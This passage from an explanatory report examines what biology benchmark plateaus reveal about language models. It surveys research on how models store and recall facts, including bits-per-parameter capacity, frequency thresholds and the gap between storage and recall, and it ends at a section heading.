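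Test designers can also delay a plateau by giving each model questions near its own level. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that this reduced saturation compared with picking questions at random. But it works only if the test contains enough hard questions.

Ability in this theory reflects reasoning as well as knowledge of facts. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 reported that WMDP scores were more strongly associated with general reasoning than with safety, and models that reasoned better tended to supply more of the hazardous knowledge. A rise in WMDP scores therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models know more. But the association doesn't show that WMDP mostly measures reasoning, since larger models tend both to reason better and to know more.

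### Gains hidden in an average

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, published by the research organisation RAND in August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues applied item response theory to tests of dual-use biology, meaning biology with both beneficial and harmful uses. They wanted to find out what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. Many of the tasks were no longer informative, but a set of harder ones still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

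Part of this result was inevitable, because models can't improve much on tasks they already pass. But they did improve on the difficult tasks, which wasn't guaranteed. An average over all tasks can make that progress look small. Suppose a test has 80 easy tasks, on which every recent model scores 98%, and 20 hard ones, which matter most. If a new model raises the score on the hard tasks from 20% to 50%, its overall score rises by only six points, from 82.4% to 88.4%.

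The study is good evidence that a flat average score doesn't mean models have stopped improving at biology. It is weaker evidence that risk increased, because the link between the difficult tasks and real-world risk is theoretical, and better reasoning alone could explain the gains.

### Which biology tests still separate models

Developers have relied heavily on tests that saturate. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight companies' biological risk evaluations for Epoch AI. Benchmarks with fixed, automatically graded questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. On most of the published benchmarks, models went from scoring below the expert baseline in early 2023 to well above it by June 2025, and many scores were approaching 100%.

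Ho and Berg looked most closely at the three published tests that companies used most often, and considered two of them, WMDP and LAB-Bench, largely saturated. They thought WMDP's questions often resembled a science quiz. LAB-Bench tests more practical research skills, but not ones chosen for their risk. In one part, models must find errors that the test's creators inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubted that these errors resemble real ones, and pointed out that anyone misusing a model could look up the correct protocol.

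They thought the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, revealed substantially more about real risk. Its questions are about troubleshooting laboratory work. The question writers drew on practical experience and tried to avoid anything people could find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

The test is also harder to pass by guessing. In its recommended format, a model must select every correct statement from a list and none of the incorrect ones. If a list had five statements, each of which might be true or false, blind guessing would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on a multiple-choice question with four options and one correct answer.

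In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score on this test, 43.8%. Anthropic had described the test as saturated because models exceeded the expert baseline, but Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. Scores would level off near 44% only if about half of the questions were faulty. MMLU's virology exam shows that this can happen, but Ho and Berg considered it implausible for an extensively reviewed test.

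The WMDP paper treats low scores as reassuring and high ones as ambiguous. Ho and Berg do too, and their reason is that benchmarks leave out so much of what happens in a real laboratory. They give more weight to a high score on the virology test than to one on WMDP, but still hesitate to infer uplift from a set of questions.

### What a plateau can establish

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what an AI safety evaluation measured and what claims its result supports. For a flat score, the answers depend on where the score levels off and which questions models still get wrong.

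A plateau near 100% on a sound test, such as MMLU's college biology exam, is good evidence both that models have learned nearly all the material the test covers and that the test can no longer measure improvement.

When scores level off below the maximum, the total alone doesn't show whether models stopped learning. For example, three successive models might each score 88 on a 100-question beekeeping exam. If they all miss the same 12 questions and choose the same "wrong" options, the answer key is probably wrong, although the models may have learned a common misconception instead. If they miss the same 12 but choose different wrong options, none of them has probably learned those facts, and learning on that part of the exam has stalled. If each misses a different 12, the models have learned different things, and gains on some questions are offset by losses on others.

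Even if scores have truly plateaued, models may still be learning facts that the test hardly covers. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, 20 of which concern findings from specialist papers, and a new model can recall half of such findings, up from a quarter for the previous model. It will answer about five more questions correctly, which raises the score by half a point. At scores near 88%, the sampling error is about one point, so the exam can't detect that specialist knowledge has doubled.

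WMDP has a larger share of specialist questions than this imaginary exam, but it may still test few facts that are rarely published. The small rise in biology scores since GPT-4 could therefore mean either that models had little left to learn or that they have since learned a great deal that WMDP doesn't test.

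## How does a model store facts, and how many can it hold?

Research on how models store facts offers another way to judge how much biology they had left to learn after 2023. A model can lack a fact because it didn't have the capacity to store it, or because the fact appeared too rarely in training. Experiments suggest that the models of 2023 had far more capacity than textbook science needs, so most of their gaps probably came from facts that appeared too rarely.

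### From repeated sentences to an answer

Suppose a model has to finish the sentence "The Millbrook Beekeeping Club first met in". Its attention layers move information between words, and its feed-forward layers transform the information held at each word. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research on how these layers produce an answer. First, attention combines the words of the club's name into a single representation. The feed-forward layers then act like a lookup table, using that representation to add what the model has stored about the club, such as its village and the year it began. A late attention layer picks out the year, which the sentence calls for, and the model predicts "1911".

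The lookup table consists of parameters, and training fills it through the same small adjustments that improve all the model's predictions. Zucchet and colleagues observed this in a small model they trained on invented biographies. The model first learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces are common. Its progress then stalled, and it could not yet recall facts about any particular person. After this plateau, it began to link people to their own birthplaces and employers. The plateau lasted longer when the data included more people.

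During the plateau, the model was developing the attention steps that recall depends on. When the researchers restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had passed this stage, the plateau disappeared. A large model well into pretraining presumably has these steps already, so how much it learns about a new fact depends on how much each exposure adds.

Varied wording matters too, because a model can memorise a sentence without being able to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, describe earlier experiments in which models saw each invented biography in only one fixed wording. The models could complete the original sentences but answered almost no questions about the people in them. Models that saw the same facts in many wordings could answer the questions. Varied wording probably helps because only the name and the fact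 stay the same across sentences, so the model can't rely on the surrounding words.

### How a fact takes hold and fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured the effect of single exposures to a passage. They continued pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, on ordinary text with 120 invented passages added, one of them about a government of Mars. The model saw 40 of the passages once, another 40 passages ten times in identical wording, and the other 40 passages ten times in different wording each time. The repeated exposures came 100 training steps apart, and each step covered about four million tokens.

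The probability that the model gave to the correct endings of 1,800 test sentences jumped after each exposure and fell again while the model trained on other text. The next exposure added to whatever gain was left. Repeating identical text produced bigger jumps than varying the wording, but those gains faded faster, and the two methods were about level by the end of the experiment.

The fading followed a simple pattern. Each time the number of steps since the last exposure grew tenfold, the model lost about the same share of its original gain. For facts presented in varied wording midway through OLMo's pretraining, and tested with reworded sentences, the measured rate implies

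share remaining ≈ 1 − 0.23 × log<sub>10</sub>(steps since the gain peaked).

About 54% of the gain is left after 100 steps and 31% after 1,000. If the trend continued, nothing would be left after roughly 22,000 steps, or 90 billion tokens. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers followed the model for only about 1,500 steps after the last exposure. For the other conditions they tested in the larger OLMo model at its normal batch size (the amount of text in each training step), the estimate ranges from about 70 billion tokens to a little over a trillion. With batches one-sixteenth as large, they estimated that the gain would vanish dozens of times sooner.

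If a fact comes up too rarely, the model may never learn it, however long training lasts. Suppose the model starts out considering 500 founding years for the Millbrook club equally likely, which gives the right one a probability of 0.2%. Suppose also that each exposure adds 0.5 to the natural logarithm of that probability, multiplying it by about 1.65. If nothing fades, 11 exposures bring the probability to around 50%. But if the exposures are so far apart that half of the accumulated gain fades before each new one, the total gain in the logarithm never exceeds 1, and the probability never passes 0.54%.

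Chang and colleagues call the longest gap at which a model can still learn a fact the learnability threshold, and suggest that it explains why models miss rare facts. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, a fact would need between 13 and 200 evenly spaced exposures to keep the gaps below the vanishing points they estimated for normal batches. That many exposures would not guarantee a correct answer, since the researchers measured probabilities and did not check what the model would write. They also expect the threshold to vary with the type of fact and the number of related facts in the data.

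The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo gained more from each exposure to a fact than the 1-billion-parameter version. But a model late in pretraining gained no more per exposure than it had earlier. Chang and colleagues conclude that more training data helps mainly because more facts appear often enough for the model to learn them, not because the model learns faster.

Later training also affects whether a model retains a fact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others. When they taught the later facts by repeating the same statements, the model answered only 8% or 9% of questions about the first fact correctly, regardless of how it had learned that fact. When they taught the later facts through varied examples, the model could still use the first one. Even when the model could no longer answer, it usually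 gave the original statement a higher probability than it had before learning the fact, so a model that answers incorrectly may still retain some trace of what it learned.

### Counting what a model holds

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that a model's storage is finite. A model with *W* parameters of *b* bits each can be in at most 2<sup>*bW*</sup> different states. Suppose 1,000 beekeeping clubs each began in one of 500 possible years. There are 500<sup>1000</sup> possible lists of founding years, and a model that can learn any of them needs a separate state for each. It must therefore hold at least 1,000 × log<sub>2</sub>500, or about 9,000 bits.

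This gives the minimum size for a perfectly efficient model. To find out how efficient real models are, Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They chose most details at random so that no model could infer them. The number of bits in a detail is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values it could take.

| Detail | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
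| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Whole person | | 47.6 |

The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this adds no bits because the employer determines the city. Learning which names belong to the population adds a few more bits per person.

Allen-Zhu and Li counted partly learned facts. If a detail has *n* equally likely values and the model gives the right one a probability *p*, it has stored log<sub>2</sub>(*np*) bits. A model that has learned nothing about a person's birth city gives each of the 200 possible cities a probability of 1/200, so it has stored zero bits. If it gives the right city a probability of 50%, it has stored 6.64 of the 7.64 bits needed to identify the city with certainty. They added up the bits for everyone in the data and divided the total by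 the number of parameters.

They trained models of one million to 500 million parameters, mostly versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI design. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their shape, and none stored more than 2.3. Models with some spare capacity learned nearly all the facts. A thousand exposures don't require a thousand passes through the data, since a single pass through the web may include a well-known fact a million times.

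The models could also use what they had stored. Allen-Zhu and Li gave them practice questions about half of the people and then tested them on the other half. Most of the knowledge carried over, although accuracy was lower by a factor of about 1.2 in the fullest models.

Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training barely changed how much the models could store, so they were storing about a quarter of the theoretical maximum of 8 bits per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Ordinary models with the same total number of parameters held about 1.3 times as much.

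### Fewer exposures and low-quality text

Capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training. It was lower by a further factor of up to 1.3 in models built like Llama and Mistral, two families of open models.

Low-quality text reduced storage far more. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture in which one eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies and the rest were "junk". With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than models given the same exposures without junk. More exposures closed much of the gap. Compared with that no-junk baseline, the models stored 3 times less at 300 exposures, 1.5 times less at 600 and 1.3 times less at 1,000.

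The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people, most of whom the model never saw twice. In effect, the experiment mixed moderately rare facts with a long tail of much rarer ones. The model learned almost nothing about the tail, which still interfered with learning the other facts. When the junk instead repeated facts about the same 1,000 people, it did no harm.

*Cram Less to Fit More* similarly finds that when the training data contains more facts than a model can hold, the model stores fewer than it has room for. The shortfall is worse when some facts are much more common than others. The paper's remedy is to remove some of the training data.

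Labels also helped models store useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, the loss of capacity at 100 exposures shrank from twentyfold to twofold. The models learned to prioritize marked text without being told to. Web addresses might serve the same purpose in real training data, by distinguishing an encyclopedia from a page of product serial numbers. Developers who selected or labelled their data carefully could therefore have taught a model much more science without making it larger.

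### Why another experiment found 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by training small models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token, so it contained 704 bits. As the researchers added sequences, the total that a model stored rose and then levelled off. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

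The difference in tasks probably explains most of the gap between 2 and 3.6. Random sequences have no grammar to learn, and every token counts towards the total. Biographies are in English, so a model uses some of its capacity for sentence patterns, which Allen-Zhu and Li don't count. It must also learn to recognize the same fact in differently worded sentences.

Longer training can't be the whole explanation. In Morris and colleagues' set-up, a ten-million-parameter model given just enough sequences to fill it would have seen each one about 40,000 times during training. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) also allowed up to 40,000 exposures in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, but they used invented facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". They looked for the smallest model that could learn every fact in a set perfectly. For their largest set, 49,920 facts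 of about 14 bits each, that model had around 320,000 parameters, so it stored 2.2 bits per parameter. Their six larger sets all gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

About 2 bits per parameter seems the better guide for facts, although Basareh and colleagues conclude that capacity grows exponentially with a model's width and that large models may hold much more than earlier estimates imply. The growth they report doesn't count the parameters in the embedding table, which has a row for each person, place or relation. In their largest experiment, the table made up 99% of the model. When it is included, their results agree closely with those of Allen-Zhu and Li.

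Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, a model can store very little of its training text. A model with eight billion parameters would hold about 29 billion bits. If it were trained on 15 trillion tokens, as one recent model of that size was, that would be about one bit for every 500 tokens. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise individual passages until they are full, then increasingly replace these memories with patterns that apply to many passages.

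### How much room does textbook science need?

Suppose that textbook biology and chemistry contain a million separate facts of 30 bits each. Thirty bits is generous, because that is enough to pick out one possibility in a billion, whereas a founding year takes about nine bits. The facts would total 30 million bits. If each parameter stores 2 bits, they would fit in 15 million parameters, roughly 0.2% of a seven-billion-parameter model.

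The answer depends on the training conditions, so the table applies the rates that Allen-Zhu and Li found to the same million facts.

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed | Share of a 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | 15 million | 0.2% |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 30 million | 0.4% |
| 1,000 exposures, seven-eighths junk | 0.77 | 39 million | 0.6% |
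| 300 exposures, seven-eighths junk | 0.33 | 90 million | 1.3% |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk | 0.05 | 600 million | 8.6% |

Even under the worst of these conditions, the facts would take up less than a tenth of a small model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, the amount a seven-billion-parameter model can hold at 2 bits per parameter. The estimate relies on a rough guess about how much knowledge 20 billion words contain, but that guess would have to be too low by a very large factor before textbook biology alone would not fit.

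Limited capacity therefore did not keep textbook science out of 2023 models. Zephyr-7B had learned only about half of the answers in college biology, but the reason is more likely too little training on the right text than a lack of room, especially since later models of the same size did much better on proxy biology.

Storage space becomes a more serious constraint as more obscure facts are included. Ten million specialist facts of 30 bits each would need 300 million parameters at 1 bit per parameter, but six billion at the lowest rate in the table. Storing the whole long tail of obscure facts would take even more. Li cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database, after 100 passes through it. Basareh and colleagues think the study behind this estimate trained its models too briefly and tuned them too little, so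 the true requirement may be lower. These estimates don't account for how often facts appear in real text, which also affects recall.

### From invented facts to real models

All these rates come from small experiments. The largest model in Allen-Zhu and Li's main tests had half a billion parameters, and Basareh and colleagues used fewer than 50,000 facts. Applying the results to a leading commercial model assumes they hold at hundreds or thousands of times the size.

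Invented facts are also independent of one another, which scientific facts usually aren't. A student who knows that all insects have six legs doesn't need to memorise the number separately for bees, wasps and ants. Basareh and colleagues found that a smaller model could learn a whole set of facts when some followed from others, as "B is A's sibling" follows from "A is B's sibling". Much of textbook biology therefore probably takes less space than the same number of random facts, but isolated measurements and names can't be compressed this way.

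Real models also have to divide their capacity between facts, grammar, reasoning, programming and everything else they learn. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that language and reasoning take precedence because they reduce the training loss more than random facts do. A model's capacity for such facts may therefore be far smaller than its parameter count suggests. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) reports experiments on mixtures of random facts and more structured data, where changing the proportions could abruptly shift capacity from one to the other. It is therefore risky to assume that every large model devotes the same share of its parameters to biology.

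A model that runs short of space can become confident that false statements are true. Guo and Li studied an idealised model that has to judge whether statements are true but can't store all the information it needs. They proved that the best strategy for reducing its loss is to be confident that every true statement is true and equally confident that some false ones are. Small models trained on random strings behaved the same way. This may partly explain why GPT-4's mistakes about specialist science sounded so convincing to the experts who tested it.

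## Why do models recall common facts and miss rare ones?

If models miss facts mainly because those facts appeared too rarely in training, accuracy should rise with the number of times a fact appears. Testing this requires counting those appearances, which is hard because a training set can contain trillions of tokens and a fact can be worded in many ways. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the documents relevant to each question in several large training sets and found that models answer more accurately when there are more of them. Later studies confirm this, but they cast doubt on estimates of how large a model would have to be to learn rare facts, and on whether a model that can't answer a question has failed to store the fact.

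### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal and colleagues used trivia questions, such as which city the poet Dante was born in. A program called an entity linker recorded which people, places and things each training document mentioned, treating different names for the same thing as one. It did the same for the questions and answers. A document counted as relevant to the Dante question if it mentioned both Dante and Florence, the answer. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

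A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying he was born there, so the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it. The counts therefore measure exposure only loosely. If a question has 100 relevant documents, only about 30 may state the answer, although the linker also misses some documents that do.

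The researchers then put the questions to models whose training text was public. The largest, a version of BLOOM with 176 billion parameters, was about 25% accurate on questions with around ten relevant documents and over 55% accurate on those with around 10,000. It was also over four times as accurate as a 560-million-parameter version on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents. A second family of models and a second set of questions showed the same pattern.

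People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. When the two main entities in a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence, appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted accuracy, so frequent separate mentions were not enough.

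Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the documents caused the correct answers. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web collection, then chose 100 questions at each level of frequency, deleted all the documents relevant to them (about 30% of the collection) and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had only a few, and the deletion made little difference to those. The second model also had 30% less training, which made it slightly worse overall, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

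Collecting more text of the same sort would probably not help much. The researchers compared five training sets that different groups had assembled separately, and the same facts tended to be rare in all of them. The rank correlations between the document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order.

### How a model can look nearly complete and lack most facts

Many frequencies in natural text follow Zipf's law, which *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes as a power law. If you rank items from most to least common, their frequency falls as a power of their rank. In the simplest version, the most common fact appears *C* times and the fact of rank *r* appears *C*/*r* times, so the second most common fact appears half as often as the first, and the tenth appears a tenth as often.

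Suppose there are a million facts and *C* is also a million, so the most common fact appears a million times and the rarest appears once. Suppose a model learns exactly the facts that appear at least *t* times. Since *C*/*r* is at least *t* for ranks up to *C*/*t*, a model with a threshold of 100 knows 10,000 facts, or 1% of the total.

Those 10,000 facts make up a much larger share of the text. The mentions of the top *K* facts add up to *C*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*), which is close to *C*(ln *K* + 0.577). Their share of all mentions is therefore

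(ln 10,000 + 0.577) / (ln 1,000,000 + 0.577) = 9.79 / 14.39 = 68%.

The last three columns of the table are also the scores the model would get on three exams. One exam has questions about facts chosen at random. In another, each fact comes up as often as it appears in the text. The third has the same number of questions at each of six levels of rarity: facts that appear 1 to 10 times, 10 to 100 times, and so on up to a million.

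| Threshold (appearances) | Facts known | Facts picked at random | Weighted by frequency | Spread evenly over rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 36% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 68% | 67% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10% | 84% | 83% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model with a threshold of 10 scores 84% on the frequency-weighted exam but cannot recall 900,000 of the million facts. Both this model and the model with a threshold of 100, which recalls a tenth as many facts, would get full marks on an exam that covered only the 10,000 most common facts, as a textbook exam might.

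The number of known facts is proportional to 1/*t*, so dividing the threshold *t* by ten multiplies the number of known facts by ten. Exam scores grow only logarithmically because of how the exam distributes its questions across facts. Each tenfold cut in the threshold adds about 16 points when questions are weighted by frequency and about 17 when they are spread evenly over rarity. The two exams give similar scores because, under this form of the law, each tenfold range of frequency contributes about the same number of mentions.

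Real frequencies can fall faster than this. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) analysed 65,000 research concepts in *Predictable Confabulations* and found that frequency fell roughly in inverse proportion to rank to the power 1.23. With that exponent, a tenfold cut in the threshold would multiply the number of known facts by about 6.5. The exponent was between 3 and 4 in niche topics.

Recall also improves gradually around the threshold. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of web text, with each person appearing between one and 256 times. The small model they trained seldom learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly ten and 100 exposures.

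### How much a larger model lowers the threshold

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to learn rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in an almost perfect straight line with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM has. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 10<sup>15</sup>.

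Around the same time, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) concluded more pessimistically in *When Not to Trust Language Models* that larger models did better overall, but nearly all the improvement was on popular subjects. They wrote 14,000 questions from entries in Wikidata, such as who directed a certain film, and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with six billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and a version of GPT-3, probably several times larger again, scored 19%.

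Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, found almost the reverse. They trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact. On facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, all the models scored between 79% and 89%, and the larger ones had no consistent advantage. On rarer facts, the larger version of each design outscored the smaller one.

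These results are consistent if a larger model gains most on facts near its threshold. Size would then make little difference to facts that even a small model knows, or to facts too rare for any of the compared models to have learned. Mallen and colleagues' least popular subjects were probably below the threshold of all their models, whereas Christoph and colleagues' most frequent facts were above it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of capitals and official languages. Across all six kinds of fact, however, recall in one model family rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion.

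*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast the threshold falls as models grow. The researchers mixed invented biographies into web text at varying frequencies, trained models of several sizes, and recorded the frequency at which each model's accuracy dropped below 80%. This frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15. In the Zipf example, a model ten times as large would have a threshold about 14 times lower and know about 14 times as many facts, but its score on the frequency-weighted exam would rise by only about 18 points.

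A law of this kind would also produce the straight line that Kandpal and colleagues found, because scores on an exam with questions ranging from common to rare facts would rise with the logarithm of model size. But it makes their extrapolation look too pessimistic, since a model would have to be only about 55 times as large to lower its threshold from 100 appearances to one. Neither estimate is reliable. The factor of 55 comes from small models and doesn't account for forgetting between widely spaced exposures. Their figure of 10<sup>18</sup> comes from extending a line across nearly seven orders of magnitude, based on models that span fewer than three.

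Newer and much larger models suggest an answer somewhere between the two. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models to list ten scholarly works on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the works existed, whether the details were right and whether they were relevant. They fitted this curve to the results for 16 of the models:

quality = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.48 log<sub>10</sub>*P* + 0.46 log<sub>10</sub>*S* − 5.19))).

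Quality runs from 0 to 1, *P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic. For a model with 100 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, the sum inside the brackets is 2.96 + 1.84 − 5.19 = −0.39, which gives a quality of about 0.40. Ten times as many parameters would raise the quality to 0.75, and ten times as many works would raise it to 0.52.

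The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic, although the rounded coefficients they published give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far below 10<sup>15</sup>. But the task is easier than recalling a particular fact, because a model can choose the ten works it knows best.

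The works that models got right are also consistent with a citation threshold that falls as models get larger. Among the works that the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 got right, the median had 2,419 citations. For the 405-billion-parameter version, the median was 806.

The curve explains about 60% of the variation in quality, leaving about 40% to other influences. The study is also correlational. Smith and colleagues couldn't see the training data, and a topic with more works has both more facts to learn and more mentions of each.

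### Stored but out of reach

A model may have stored a rare fact even if it can't produce it when asked, which is the most important revision to the older account. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving a model the original passage up to the answer and asking it to continue the text or answer a question about what came next. They tested recall by asking questions without the passage.

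GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 85% of the popular ones and 63% of the rare ones.

Part of the difference between storage and recall comes from the scoring. The study counted a fact as stored if the model succeeded at either of two tasks, but as recalled only if the model answered all four questions about it. The passages, which averaged 116 words, may also have contained clues. Developers also tend to favour Wikipedia when they choose training data, which gives even its obscure pages an advantage over other sources. The study therefore doesn't show that models have stored 95% of the facts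 in specialist papers.

Two of the four questions reversed the fact. A model might correctly name the Boardwalk club as the venue of Oasis's first gig but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig there. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With multiple-choice options, reversed questions were generally no harder. A model can therefore score points on a multiple-choice test such as WMDP by recognising facts it could not produce unaided.

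Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that reasoning models had failed to recall directly, and it helped most with rare ones. It narrowed Gemini 3 Pro's gap in recall between popular and rare facts from 21 points to 12.5. Reasoning helped with only 5% to 20% of the facts that the models had apparently not stored. A newer model can therefore do better on rare facts without having learned more of them in pretraining.

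### What else matters besides frequency

In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) treat rarity as the common factor but trace the loss of rare facts to every stage of building and using a model. In pretraining, more common text can overwrite what little a model has learned about a rare fact. Unusual names also tend to break into many tokens, which makes them harder to learn as units. Post-training can teach a model to hedge or decline on obscure questions. Finally, many systems discard improbable tokens as they write an answer, which may remove a correct but rare one. This last loss is probably small, since a model that gives the right answer a very low probability would rarely have produced it anyway.

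The number of exposures a model needs to learn a fact depends on how much else it has to learn. Gu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters on web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 people. It saw each biography about 3,000 times and remembered almost none, while Lu and Zhang's smaller model learned most facts about its 20,000 people from 100 exposures. Gu and colleagues attribute such failures to limited capacity, which the model uses for ordinary web pages when each biography is a tiny part of the text.

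The quality of a source can affect recall. A source that states facts compactly shows a model each fact more often in the same amount of text. Gu and colleagues took real Wikipedia biographies and added short entries that listed only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When these entries totaled 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts, even though biographical text made up the same share of its training data. Smith and colleagues found that Llama models recalled scholarly works better than Gemma and Qwen models of similar size, and thought cleaner or more relevant training data might be the reason.

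Seeing a fact in several wordings helps a model use it as well as recall it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, varied examples helped most with questions that required applying a fact or combining it with another. The wording of the question seems to matter much less for large models. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in results between questions that closely followed Wikipedia's text and natural rephrasings.

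Lu and Zhang tested the effect of numerical precision by training matched models in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and in a 4-bit format that takes less compute. On web text, the 4-bit models needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, but their loss was only 2% higher. Average loss barely reflects such a difference because it depends mostly on common material. In the biographies, the most frequently mentioned ninth of the people accounted for half of all exposures. Two models with nearly the same pretraining loss can therefore differ noticeably in the rare facts they recall.

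**Interference from similar facts.** A common fact can displace a rarer one that resembles it. If 100 documents describe a beekeeping club in one town called Millbrook and a single document describes a club in another Millbrook, a model asked about the second club may give the founding year of the first. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial statements that shared most of their words, with one version between two and 100 times as common as the other. The rate at which models gave the common answer to the rare question rose linearly with the logarithm of that ratio, and also rose with model size. Larger models still recall more rare facts overall, but this suggests that they may improve less on rare facts that closely resemble common ones.

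**Models can infer or guess some rare facts.** Mallen and colleagues found that models scored well on questions about which country something was in, even when the subject was obscure, probably because a model can infer the country from the name. In the study by Christoph and colleagues, the fitted curve implies 12% accuracy on facts with no matching sentence. Some of that accuracy is luck, because the questions offered a set of possible answers, and some may come from matching sentences that the count missed, but some is probably inference.

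A model cannot infer arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from other facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that this reasoning does not apply to systematic facts such as arithmetic.

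## What did larger pretraining runs add after 2023?

If models miss facts mainly because those facts are rare, larger pretraining runs should have added many rare facts but few common ones. Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes (April 2026, later revised) is a good test of this because its questions range from facts that nearly every model knows to facts that hardly any do. GPT-4.5 is also a good test because OpenAI scaled up its pretraining without training it to reason. In both cases, larger models recalled many more rare facts. But GPT-4.5 did only slightly better than GPT-4 on proxy biology, and it did worse than reasoning models on most of OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities.

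### How the probes work

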